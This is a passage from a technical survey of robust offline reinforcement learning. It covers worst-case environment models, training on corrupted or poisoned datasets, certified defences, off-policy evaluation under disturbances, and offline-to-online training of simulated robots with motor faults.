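Lu and colleagues show that a milder adversary combined with a discount gives the same number. This adversary may only reweight outcomes that occur in the nominal environment, multiplying each probability by at most 1/(1 − ρ), and the result is then multiplied by 1 − ρ. In the first example, with ρ = 0.2, the adversary can raise the bad outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.125. The average becomes 8.75, and 0.8 × 8.75 = 7, as before.

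Adding a fail state to the two-state problem shows how the assumption helps. The adversary now sends the agent to the fail state, which is worse than the bad state. The worst-case return is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, whatever the agent would do in the bad state. This lets the learner find an optimal robust policy even though it still doesn't know which action is right in the bad state. If a real disturbance puts the agent in that state, it has to guess, but its return will not fall below the guaranteed 2.71.

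For problems that satisfy the assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm called OPROVI-TV. Before each episode, it estimates the nominal transition probabilities from the data collected so far and computes robust values with the dual form. It adds a bonus to the values of rarely tried actions, picks the policy with the highest resulting value, and runs it in the undisturbed environment. The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about the environment but optimistic about gaps in its data. This optimism is safe for an online learner because trying an overrated action corrects the estimate. P²MPO learns offline and can't make that correction, so it has to be pessimistic about both.

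The next table shows how much data is needed to come within ε of the best worst-case return, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The figures for a fixed dataset and for interaction are in episodes. The first row is in single steps and uses 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

| Access to the nominal environment | Condition | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any state and action on request | None | min(H, 1/ρ) · H² · S · A / ε² |
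| Fixed dataset, with P²MPO | Finite C | C · H⁴ · S² · A / ε² |
| Interaction from a fixed start | None | No amount is enough in general |
| Interaction from a fixed start | Lowest worst-case value is zero | min(H, 1/ρ) · H² · S · A / ε² |

P²MPO also covers problems with infinitely many states, and proofs for such general methods tend to give looser bounds in simple cases. The larger figure for the fixed dataset is therefore not evidence that offline learning needs more data.

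More surprisingly, a larger ρ reduces the data needed to learn by interaction. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is a tenth of what it is without an adversary. At every step the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ, so being in a good state helps for only about 1/ρ steps. Learning is easier because there is less return to gain and estimation errors have less time to add up.

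### Stock control with a fail state

The July 2026 revision of the paper applies the algorithm to a warehouse that reorders a single product, for which future demand may differ from past demand. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting, and the action is the order size. If the backlog exceeds a set limit, the model moves to a fail state with zero reward for the rest of the planning period. This fail state ensures that the model satisfies the assumption. The number of episodes needed grows with the number of stock levels and order sizes, but not with the range of possible demand.

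This convenience has two drawbacks. The model does not represent what happens after the backlog limit is exceeded, so the policy cannot learn how to recover from a severe shortage. The set of environments is also wider than the set of possible demand changes. Suppose the warehouse holds 50 units and demand never exceeds 20 per period. A full warehouse therefore cannot run out in one period, but with ρ = 0.1 the total variation set includes an environment in which it drops into the fail state 10 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues prove that the wider set contains every real demand shift, so the guarantee is valid, but it may be lower than necessary.

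### Later extensions

Most follow-up work has extended the positive result to other settings. Lu et al. list 2025 papers by He et al. and by Ghosh et al. on sets that use other distances, and another by Ghosh et al. on large problems where the learner must generalise between states. Zheng and Lin studied several interacting agents in the same year, as did Farhat et al.

The 2026 revision includes a game in which an opponent also acts in the training environment and tries to lower the learner's reward. The game resembles the adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues but adds a perturbed environment. The learner sees the results of the opponent's actions throughout training, but it never sees the perturbed environment. The guarantee for that environment again requires a state whose value is zero, now for every pair of policies.

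The opponent and the worst-case environment cannot be merged into one stronger opponent, because the opponent picks its action without seeing the learner's current action, while the environment may respond differently to each action. In Pinto and colleagues' adversarial training, however, the simulator actually applies the force to the robot's foot, so the robot visits the states that the force leads to. The support shift therefore disappears for disturbances of that kind.

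### Which new data to collect

The problems behind the two impossibility results require different data. In Zanette's problem, the learner can take the missing action once it knows which one to try, so a second round of collection, planned using data from the first, is enough. In Lu and colleagues' problem, planning does not help because the learner cannot reach the missing state without another starting point or a disturbance that takes it there.

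Additional undisturbed runs of the current policy provide neither. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 trajectories, and only one shows a sagging Hopper at the step considered earlier. The sum for the disturbed environment is then about 401. Adding 500 more trajectories of the same kind lowers the error bound by about 2 percent. If the robot is instead sagging at that step in all 500 new trajectories, with suitable torques, the sum falls to about 1.5 and the bound becomes almost 17 times smaller. Reaching the same bound with ordinary trajectories would take about 2.8 million of them. This calculation covers only one step and one environment, and a real dataset would need such additions for many postures.

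In a simulator, the engineer can start episodes in unusual postures directly. On a physical robot, someone has to place it in those postures or push it into them, which is slower and may damage it, but the motors don't have to be faulty if the size of the possible fault is known. For weak motors and small sensor errors, deliberately varying the torques may be enough to reach the same postures. For pushes and slippery floors, the training has to include the disturbance or its aftermath, whether the learner is online or offline.

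## Learning from a dataset that has been tampered with

The coverage results assume that every record in the dataset is true. In practice, sensors fail during recording, annotators make mistakes, and someone may alter records on purpose. An online learner can retry an action if the result looks suspicious, but an offline learner has to judge from the rest of the dataset whether to believe the record. These errors affect only the training data, and the policy will run in the undisturbed environment.

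### How much damage a few false records can do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a standard model from robust statistics. (This is a different group from the one that studied false sensor readings.) The model starts with N clean transitions (s, a, r, s'). An adversary inspects them all and replaces any εN of them with arbitrary transitions. The learner then receives the altered dataset without knowing which ones were replaced.

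The paper deals with linear Markov decision processes, in which a known list of d numbers, called features, describes each state-action pair. Expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. A problem with S states and A actions is a special case with d = S × A. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of

d · H · ε

for episodes of H steps. This holds even if the adversary alters only rewards, and more data do not help.

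Suppose 100,000 records are spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, and every reward is 0 or 1. With ε = 0.001, the adversary can alter 100 records. If all 100 belong to one pair, they make up 10 percent of its 1,000 records, and altering them can shift the pair's average reward by 0.1. Suppose the learner sees an average reward of 0.55 for that pair's action and 0.50 for the alternative. Either the data are clean and the first action is better by 0.05, or the adversary raised its average from 0.45 and it is worse by 0.05. The dataset looks the same in both cases, so any choice loses 0.05 per step in one of them.

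An uneven dataset makes this easier for the adversary, because at least one pair then has fewer than 1,000 records. Once d reaches 1/ε, the adversary can rewrite every record of one pair.

Robust supervised learning has methods whose error does not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between this and offline reinforcement learning to the number of separate quantities that must be estimated from the data. An offline learner has to estimate an average for each state-action pair, and the adversary can concentrate all of its corruption on one pair.

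### Regression that tolerates false records

Their algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), works backwards through the episode:

1. It splits the dataset at random into H parts, one for each step, and starts with the last step.
2. For each record in that part, it computes the target r + V(s'), where V is its value estimate for the following step.
3. It fits a linear function of the features to these targets with a robust regression method, which limits the influence of false records.
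4. If coverage is incomplete, it subtracts a penalty that is larger where the data are thin. It then picks the action with the highest remaining value and moves back one step.

With full coverage, R-LSVI needs no penalty. Let ξ measure the weakest coverage, which in a problem with finitely many state-action pairs is the rarest pair's share of the data. If the rewards are not very noisy, false records add at most on the order of H³ε/ξ to the loss. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, this bound is at best H³dε, which matches the unavoidable loss except for the powers of H. If ε is larger than ξ, the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

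With partial coverage, R-LSVI can still compete with any policy whose states and actions the data cover. The loss from false records is then of order H²d√(κε), where κ plays a similar role to the coverage coefficient in the previous section. The square root makes this loss much larger when ε is small. For example, if ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, which is a hundred times as large as ε.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) removes the square root from the corruption term when the adversary interferes during data collection. For linear problems, the term is of order dζ/n, where ζ is the total amount of corruption and n is the number of episodes. This matches the known lower bound.

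Their method gives less weight to records that resemble few others, because a false record has the most influence where similar records are scarce. It measures each record's uncertainty, u, and sets its weight to 1/max(1, u/α). In a problem with separate state-action pairs, u starts at about 1/√n, where n is the number of records for that pair. With α = 0.1, four records of a rare action get a weight of 0.2 each on the first pass, while 10,000 records of a common action keep a weight of 1. The new weights change the uncertainties, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the weights settle. In experiments with corrupted data, a practical version scored 104 percent higher than the previous best uncertainty-based method.

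### When nobody knows how much is false

R-LSVI's penalty depends on ε, and the weights depend on ζ through α. An engineer will rarely know either number. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no offline learner can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless its input specifies which kind it has.

A slot machine has two arms, and each payout is worth one point. In a record of 1,000 pulls, arm 2 accounts for 990 and paid out half the time, while arm 1 accounts for ten and paid out every time. If the data are clean, arm 1 is much better. If an adversary altered 1 percent of the records, all ten wins may be forgeries and arm 1 may never pay. A learner loses half a point per pull if it trusts forged wins or distrusts real ones.

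An online learner can pull arm 1 itself. If it splits 1,000 new pulls equally between the two arms and the adversary alters ten results, the average for arm 1 moves by at most 0.02.

### Is the offline problem strictly harder?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust offline learning is a "strictly harder problem" than robust online learning. *COPA* (2022), a paper on certified defences, cites their work as a proof of this for linear problems, but the evidence in the original paper is more qualified.

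Their offline lower bound contains the dimension d, whereas the best lower bound then known for online learning was of order Hε. They note that no online algorithm had achieved Hε without additional information, so it was unknown whether one could. The difference in dimension was therefore a difference in what researchers had proved about the two settings, and later work has largely removed it.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, studied an online problem with one decision per round. The learner picks an action described by d numbers, and an adversary then alters the reward. If C is the sum of all alterations over K rounds, their algorithm's total loss is of order

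d√K + dC

apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier lower bound shows that the dC term is unavoidable. If the adversary alters a fraction ε of the rewards by 1 each, C is εK, and the average loss per round from tampering is of order dε. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still gives this bound as the optimal one.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to episodes with several steps, proving that an online learner in a linear problem can suffer a total loss of order HdC when an adversary corrupts the transitions. These online papers measure the loss accumulated during learning and the size of the alterations, while Zhang and colleagues measure the final policy's loss and the fraction of false records. The constants are therefore not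 comparable, but the loss depends on the dimension in both settings.

Ye and colleagues' 2024 paper also compares its online and offline bounds. The online bound depends on the complexity of the set of possible models, and the offline bound depends on how well the dataset covers the problem. In linear problems with good coverage, both dependences reduce to a factor of d, the feature dimension. The offline bound gets worse when coverage is poor. With d = 20, the best possible coverage value is around 0.05. A narrow dataset with a value of 0.001 would make the offline corruption term about 50 times larger, whereas an online learner could explore to collect the missing data.

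The comparison is more accurate when the amount of tampering is unknown, though it still needs qualifying. Zhang and colleagues cite an online method that tolerates an unknown ε, but it needs a helper policy that already explores well. The best online result they knew of without such a policy was in Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues' *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), which tolerated tampering in only about 1/√T of T episodes, or 1 percent of 10,000 episodes.

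He and colleagues later proved a limit for online learners as well. If an algorithm is nearly optimal on clean data and is not given C, an adversary with C somewhat above √K can make its loss grow in proportion to K. Over a million rounds, √K is 1,000, or about one reward in a thousand reversed. Below that level, not being given C adds almost nothing to the learner's loss. The offline learner in the slot machine example has no such safe range, because its ten records of arm 1 can be wrong no matter how large the rest of the dataset is.

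The online limit also depends on the adversary seeing each action before it alters the reward. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes a technique that removes the need to know C if the adversary must commit to its corruption before the agent acts. An online learner can therefore benefit from acting unpredictably, but an adversary tampering with a finished dataset can already see the actions in it.

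### Robust IQL

These algorithms have guarantees mainly for simplified problems. For neural networks, the best-known practical defence is Robust IQL, which *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* introduced as a modification of implicit Q-learning (IQL).

The researchers first added random noise to 30 percent of the transitions in D4RL datasets. Pure imitation lost only 0.4 percent of its score on average, but its score was low to begin with. EDAC, which relies on the lowest of many critics, lost 68.5 percent, and IQL lost 31.2 percent. IQL withstood false states, actions and rewards fairly well because its policy imitates recorded actions, but it did badly when the next states were false.

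A false next state can change the target r + γV(s') enormously, and ordinary training squares the error, so a few extreme targets dominate. Robust IQL replaces the squared error with the Huber loss. For an error x, this is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Suppose nine targets for the same action are 100 and a tenth, false one is 1,000. The squared error is smallest at their average, 190. The Huber loss with δ = 1 is smallest at about 100.1, because its gradient stops growing once an error exceeds δ.

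The second change in Robust IQL is to train more critics and use a chosen quantile of their estimates. IQL usually trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. This reduces the influence of false records, on which the critics tend to disagree, but it can drive the values towards minus infinity when the recorded next states are false. If five critics estimate 60, 90, 100, 105 and 110, the minimum is 60, while a quantile that selects the second-lowest estimate gives 90. The quantile still lowers the weight of a record the critics disagree on in the imitation step, but by less than the minimum would.

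Robust IQL also normalises the states so that measurements with large numerical values do not dominate. In earlier work, normalisation had brought little benefit on clean data.

The table shows scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, calculated from the published results. The policies were trained on datasets with 30 percent of the records altered, then tested in a clean environment.

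| Altered element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

The gain is largest for false next states, where IQL did worse than pure imitation. When all four elements were corrupted together, removing any one component lowered performance, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

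Robust IQL scored 70.0 on Walker2d with adversarially altered states but only 28.4 with random noise in them, so the adversarial attack was not the strongest possible. The theory also has a gap, because the proof that IQL tolerates corruption assumes a correct value function, and learning that function is the step that false next states disrupt most. The paper defends this assumption separately with an argument for the Huber loss, but the argument requires the errors in the targets to average zero, and a deliberate attacker can choose errors that don't.

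*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that Robust IQL still loses much of its performance when the states are false or when several elements are corrupted together. Its remedy is to search for network weights at which the training error stays low even if the weights change slightly. The idea is that false records create narrow, unreliable minima in the training error. Adding this method to IQL and Robust IQL consistently raised their scores under both random and adversarial corruption.

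### Poisoned rewards and hidden triggers

Average scores under random noise are a poor guide to how well an algorithm withstands a deliberate attacker. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) showed that an attacker who alters only the rewards, within a set limit and without knowing the learning algorithm, can make several leading offline algorithms learn poor policies. The attack worked on most of the D4RL datasets and algorithms tested, and did much more damage than the random reward reversals common in earlier tests. The adversarial reward test for Robust IQL also reverses rewards without optimising the attack, so Robust IQL's score of 65.0 probably overstates its protection against a capable attacker.

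A backdoor is a different kind of poisoning, in which the trained policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary test runs can miss it, so a high average return does not show that a dataset from an untrusted source is safe. *COPA* credits Kiourti and colleagues (2020) with showing that effective backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning exist.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given result. *COPA* claims to be the first such defence against poisoning for general offline reinforcement learning. It combines several policies trained on separate parts of the data.

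Such a defence is based on voting. Suppose an engineer divides the trajectories into 50 parts, trains a policy on each, and lets the 50 policies vote on every action. A false trajectory can affect only the policy trained on its part. If 40 policies choose one action and ten choose another, 14 false trajectories can at most change the vote to 26 against 24, so the decision stands. A unanimous vote is certain to withstand at most 24 false trajectories, which is 0.24 percent of a dataset of 10,000. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each policy with less data.

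Certifying one action also does not guarantee the return. If an attack changes a single vote early in an episode, the robot may enter states where the certified actions no longer apply. A certificate for the whole return has to account for every path the robot could take under the attack. It also covers only the return the policies would have earned without the attack, which may be low.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier guarantees against general poisoning were mostly theoretical results for simplified settings. The bounds for linear problems, for example, limit the loss for every attack of a given size, but their constants and assumptions make them hard to apply to a robot with a neural network policy.

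### What a fixed dataset protects against

Xu and colleagues point out that false rewards can steer an online agent towards poor states and actions, so that it never sees how a good policy would perform. The attack then does lasting damage to the agent's data as well as to its current policy. An attacker who changes only the rewards in a fixed dataset cannot do this, because the expert's actions remain on record. Conservative learning adds some protection by keeping the policy near recorded behaviour, even when false rewards make other actions look better.

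This protection is strongest when all the recorded behaviour is good. A broad dataset gives the learner more behaviour to draw on when a motor weakens, but it also contains poor behaviour that false rewards can make look good. In a narrow dataset, a few forgeries can determine the learner's estimates of rare actions. An attacker who interferes during recording can still steer the controller that collects the data.

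The other advantage of a fixed dataset is that engineers can inspect it before any policy runs. They can compare records from different sources, train several algorithms and look for disagreement, or discard suspicious trajectories and start again. An online learner may have acted on a false reward before anyone notices it.

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) automates part of auditing a dataset for tampering. It trains a classifier to distinguish a small reference set that people have checked from the main dataset, then uses the classifier's output to weight each trajectory. The policy mainly imitates the trajectories that resemble the reference set. The method does not require knowledge of how the attacker altered the data.

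In the slot machine example, auditing the dataset alone cannot show whether the ten wins are real, because they are equally consistent with a good arm and with forgery. Checking them requires outside information, such as a set of trustworthy records that includes the rare action. If 1 percent of pulls are of arm 1, a random sample of 100 trustworthy records has a 37 percent chance of containing no pulls of that arm. An engineer who knows which action is in doubt could ask for a few trustworthy pulls of that arm, which amounts to a small online experiment.

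Any new data must be trustworthy too, because repeating an observation helps little if the same fault also corrupts the repeat. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies agents that train offline and then continue online while an attacker or a faulty sensor corrupts the data in both phases.

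## Estimating worst-case performance without running the policy

Even with accurate data, a developer still has to find out how a trained policy will perform when something disturbs it. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the policy in a simulator. A developer who has only recorded data cannot do this, so they cannot easily tell a robust policy from a fragile one or choose training settings by their effect on robustness.

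### What published tests rely on

Ayabe and colleagues' search for the worst motor fault shows how much interaction it can take to measure worst-case performance. In each of 30 generations, the search scored between 45 and 120 candidate faults, depending on the robot, by running the policy for full episodes. The paper reports "over 100 trials for each generation", so the total number of episodes is unclear.

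| Robot | Total at one episode per candidate | Total at 100 episodes per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,350 | 135,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,700 | 270,000 |
| Ant | 3,600 | 360,000 |

The larger totals are more plausible, because the paper's pseudocode averages each candidate's return over several episodes, and one episode for each of the Hopper's 45 candidates would give 45 trials rather than 100. If they are right, the HalfCheetah search would take up to 270 million steps, at up to 1,000 steps per episode. Each policy needs its own search, so a developer comparing ten training settings would need ten searches.

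Offline researchers also use the simulator to choose settings that perform well without disturbances. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) objected that this breaks the offline assumption. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that even the ranking of algorithms depends on how many policies the developer is allowed to test online. The practice has continued. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) describe existing methods as relying on undocumented online tuning.

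The setting that matters most for a weak motor is how closely the policy follows the recorded actions, and it may be the hardest to choose. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that nobody can realistically tune it offline, because this requires knowing when the evaluation method stops being reliable. The paper proposes letting the user adjust it while the policy runs.

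### Estimating an ordinary return

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy, the target, from data collected with another, the behaviour policy. Importance sampling weights each recorded return by the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities and averages the results. This is correct on average over many datasets, but the developer has only one, and its estimate can be far off. Suppose the target always takes a particular action at each step, and the behaviour policy takes that action half the time. About one 20-step episode in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) then matches the target at every step. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576 and every other episode gets 0. If the target's true return is always 15, a dataset of 10,000 episodes gives an estimate of 0 about 99 percent of the time. With one match, the estimate is 1,573.

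Stepwise importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions up to that point. This makes early rewards easier to estimate but helps little in estimating the effect of a fall near the end of an episode. A TD3+BC policy picks one exact torque in each state, and the recorded torque will almost never match it.

Other methods replace the long product with the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. Yin and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions, the best of these have a mean squared error of order

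H² · τ_s · τ_a / n

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, τ_s is the largest ratio of state frequencies and τ_a is the largest ratio of action probabilities. In the example, τ_a is 2. If both policies visit every state equally often, τ_s is 1, and 10,000 episodes give an error of 0.08. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 on a return of at most 20, ignoring constants. The recordings must include every state that the target policy visits.

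Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) achieves the same order of error in these problems. It trains a critic with the usual Bellman target for a fixed policy, then estimates the policy's performance by averaging the critic's values at the start of an episode. Because the policy does not change, FQE does not keep selecting overestimated actions, but it still has to extrapolate when the policy takes an action that is not in the data. Zanette's exponential lower bound also covers evaluation, so in some problems even a very large, well-chosen dataset is not enough for an accurate estimate.

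Model-based evaluation trains a model of the environment and runs the target policy in it. The model's errors can accumulate along an episode, as they do when a policy is trained in a model. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) instead generates trajectories with a diffusion model and steers them towards the target policy's behaviour.

A developer choosing between policies only needs to rank them correctly. Paine and colleagues found that offline methods can do this reliably if the researcher carefully chooses the training algorithm and the way to estimate Q-values. However, Fellows and colleagues note that the FQE estimates in that study were much too high in several tasks, and that Paine's team had tuned FQE itself online. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, uses the simpler rule of selecting policies by the average value their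 own critics assign. This avoids online testing, but it could select a policy because its critic is overoptimistic.

### Choosing the evaluator

FQE and learned models also have settings that a developer without a simulator must choose offline. The developer can check how well a candidate critic satisfies the Bellman equation on the recordings by averaging the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s', π(s')). When outcomes are random, this test can favour a wrong critic.

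Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to one of two states. The episode ends after the agent earns 0 in one state or 100 in the other. Without discounting, the correct values are 50 for the action and 0 and 100 for the states. If the data contain equal numbers of first and second steps, the correct critic has an average squared difference of 1,250, all of it due to chance on the first step. A wrong critic that also values the action at 50 but values the states at 25 and 75 has an average of only 625.

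The LSTD-Tournament method in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem. To score a critic, it multiplies that critic's unsquared differences by each candidate critic's values in turn and averages the products for each candidate. The score is the largest average, ignoring the sign. In the example, the chance differences cancel, so the correct critic scores 0 and the wrong one scores 625.

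The guarantee requires one of the candidates to be correct and the data to cover the target policy well enough. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, using candidate critics computed from altered versions of the simulator. They also report that FQE often diverged on policies trained with CQL. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) continues work on the same problem.

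Fellows and colleagues estimate returns with an ensemble of models that represents uncertainty about the environment. Their method, SOReL, trains a policy to perform well on average over these models and predicts its return as the median over simulated episodes. The spread of the simulated returns indicates how reliable the prediction is. On simulated robots, SOReL's average prediction error was less than a quarter of FQE's. A companion method, TOReL, selects settings for other algorithms, including IQL. Its selections matched or outperformed those made by off-policy evaluation.

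These methods estimate performance in the environment that produced the data, so even a perfect estimate can lead to choosing the less robust policy. In the earlier example of two gaits, it would correctly rank the fast gait above the cautious one for that environment, but a weak knee reverses the order. The HalfCheetah tests by Ayabe and colleagues show a similar reversal between policies trained on expert and medium data.

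### Evaluating a policy under disturbance

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that conventional estimates describe how a policy would have performed in the past. They predict its future performance only if the environment stays the same.

Weak motors and false sensor readings affect the robot only through the torque it receives. The developer can therefore model these faults by changing the target policy instead of the environment, evaluating 0.7π(s) for a motor at 70 percent strength or π(ŝ) for a false reading ŝ. The recorded rewards remain valid because Ayabe and colleagues calculate the reward from the delivered torque. Ordinary off-policy evaluation can then estimate the return under any one specified fault, if the data cover the delivered torques and the resulting postures.

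Searching for the worst fault this way is riskier than evaluating a single fault. Suppose 2,700 faults all have a true return of 3,000, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 300. The lowest estimate will be around 1,950 by chance alone. The search can also miss a dangerous fault if the critic overestimates its return. It therefore needs a second check on data it did not use, and good coverage for every fault it considers.

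Changes to the environment itself, such as an icy floor, require another factor in the importance weight at every step:

P̃(s'|s, a) / P₀(s'|s, a)

Here P̃ is the disturbed environment and P₀ is the nominal one. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses such a ratio to reweight trajectories from a simulator whose transition probabilities the user cannot change.

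Suppose the robot slips on 1 percent of steps on a normal floor and on 10 percent on ice. A step with a slip gets a weight of 10, and one without gets about 0.91. The average squared weight, which largely determines how much the estimate varies, is about 1.8 for one step and about 156,000 for 20 steps, even if the data came from the target policy. If the robot never slips on the normal floor, the weight's denominator is 0 for every slip, and reweighting can't supply the missing outcomes.

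### Bounds on the worst case

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, estimate a policy's worst-case return over a whole set of environments, using only nominal data. The set contains every environment U for which

1/Λ ≤ U(s'|s, a) / P₀(s'|s, a) ≤ Λ

The developer chooses Λ. At Λ = 1 only the nominal environment qualifies, while at Λ = 2 the adversary can at most double or halve the probability of any outcome. The worst-case value of an action is

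r + γ · [ (1/Λ) · average of V(s') + (1 − 1/Λ) · average of V(s') over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes ]

Both averages come from the nominal environment, so a learner can estimate them from recordings. In the earlier example, an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one worth 0. Without immediate reward or discounting, its ordinary average is 9. At Λ = 2, the average over the worst third of outcomes is 7, and the worst-case value is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8, which corresponds to the adversary doubling the probability of the bad state to 0.2. The worst-case value falls to 6 at Λ = 4 and 2 at Λ = 8.

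Bennett and colleagues estimate the worst-case return by combining a worst-case version of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state in the worst environment. Errors in these two parts mostly affect the result through their products or squares, so errors of 0.1 in each contribute only around 0.01. With enough data and sufficiently accurate estimates of both parts, subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the estimated return gives a 95 percent lower confidence bound. For example, an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.02 gives a bound of about 0.57.

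The combined method was tested on a synthetic problem with a one-dimensional state, two actions and 20,000 recorded transitions. Its mean squared error was 0.000005 at Λ = 1 and 0.0087 at Λ = 4, so the worst case was much harder to estimate than the ordinary return. It had the lowest error at every Λ tested, but at Λ = 4 it was only slightly better than worst-case FQE alone (0.0098).

The confidence bound accounts for limited data but not for a badly chosen Λ, and data recorded without disturbances cannot show how large Λ should be. The uncertainty set defined by Λ, like one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also excludes any outcome that has zero probability in the nominal environment. In a deterministic simulator, it therefore contains only the nominal environment, however large Λ is. The worst-case bound for a Hopper policy would then equal its ordinary return, even if a weak knee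 would make the robot fall immediately.

### A certificate for sensor errors

Yao and Du (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, certify policies against an attacker who can shift each sensor reading by a distance of up to ε. The certificate covers a smoothed policy, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before choosing an action. The noise makes it harder for a small attack to change the policy's behaviour.

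An existing method for online certification provides a bound on the percentiles of the return. If p is the percentile of interest, written as a fraction, the return at p under attack is at least the unattacked return at

p' = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the noise is ten times the attack limit, so ε/σ = 0.1. For an episode of 100 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile without an attack. For 1,000 steps, the guarantee drops to the 0.08th percentile, or roughly the worst return in 1,300 episodes. Restoring the 16th percentile would take noise about 32 times the attack limit, which could make the robot fall without any attack.

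The online version runs the smoothed policy many times and sorts its returns. Yao and Du replace these runs with off-policy estimates from CoinDICE, a method that calculates confidence intervals from recorded data. Any bias in the estimates therefore carries over into the certificate.

In the experiments, the offline confidence intervals were about as long as those of the online method and became shorter with more data. For CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the interval for the reward per step was 0.0648 long, compared with a mean reward of 1.0. Training on altered observations shortened the interval to 0.0161 but also lowered the average reward. The shorter interval means that the estimate was more precise, not that the worst-case return was higher.

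### What a developer can claim

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating which changes an evaluation covered and how large they were, and claiming robustness only to those changes. If the source of a change is unknown, the evaluation cannot support a claim of robustness to a particular source.

A developer could use recordings from a healthy Hopper to report a lower confidence bound on the average return at a constant knee strength, such as 90 percent. The report would have to state the evaluation method's assumptions and show that the recordings cover the delivered torques and the resulting postures. To make a claim about every strength between 90 and 110 percent, the developer would need that coverage across the whole range and a confidence bound that accounts for searching the range for the worst strength.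 For an icy floor, the developer would also need a justified limit on how much the floor changes the robot's motion, and recordings that contain every kind of outcome the ice can cause.

Without this support, a developer can still say that a policy has a good estimated return on an undisturbed robot, or that its actions change little under small sensor errors near the recorded states, but neither establishes its worst-case return. Recordings are more useful for rejecting policies, because a reliable low estimate under one allowed fault shows that a policy is fragile, while showing that it is robust requires ruling out a low return under every allowed fault.

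## Adding adversarial interaction after offline training

A developer who can run the robot, even for a limited time, can measure how it performs with a weak motor and collect outcomes missing from the recordings. In offline-to-online learning, an agent first trains on a dataset and then continues to learn in the environment. Ayabe and colleagues (2025) added motor faults to the second phase. Scores under attack rose steeply on all three robots, though the tests probably overstate the gain.

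### The procedure

1. TD3+BC trains a policy for 5 million steps on D4RL's expert recordings, all made with healthy motors.
2. Differential evolution, the search method from the 2024 tests, looks for the constant motor faults that hurt this policy most.
3. TD3 continues to train the policy and its critic in the simulator for a million steps. It applies the faults with probability q, which is 0.5 on the Hopper and 0.1 on HalfCheetah and the Ant. The objective no longer contains the behaviour-cloning term.

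The algorithm stores each command with the outcome the faulty motor produced, so the critic can learn that a weak motor needs a larger command. Training on the altered recordings in the 2024 tests had led to the opposite correction.

The policy can detect a fault only from the robot's posture. At q = 0.1, its training objective therefore averages over mostly healthy motors, whereas the test applies the fault at every step. The paper is also inconsistent about q, which is applied once per episode in the text but at each step in the pseudocode. Under the pseudocode, a motor would weaken for scattered moments during training but permanently in the test.

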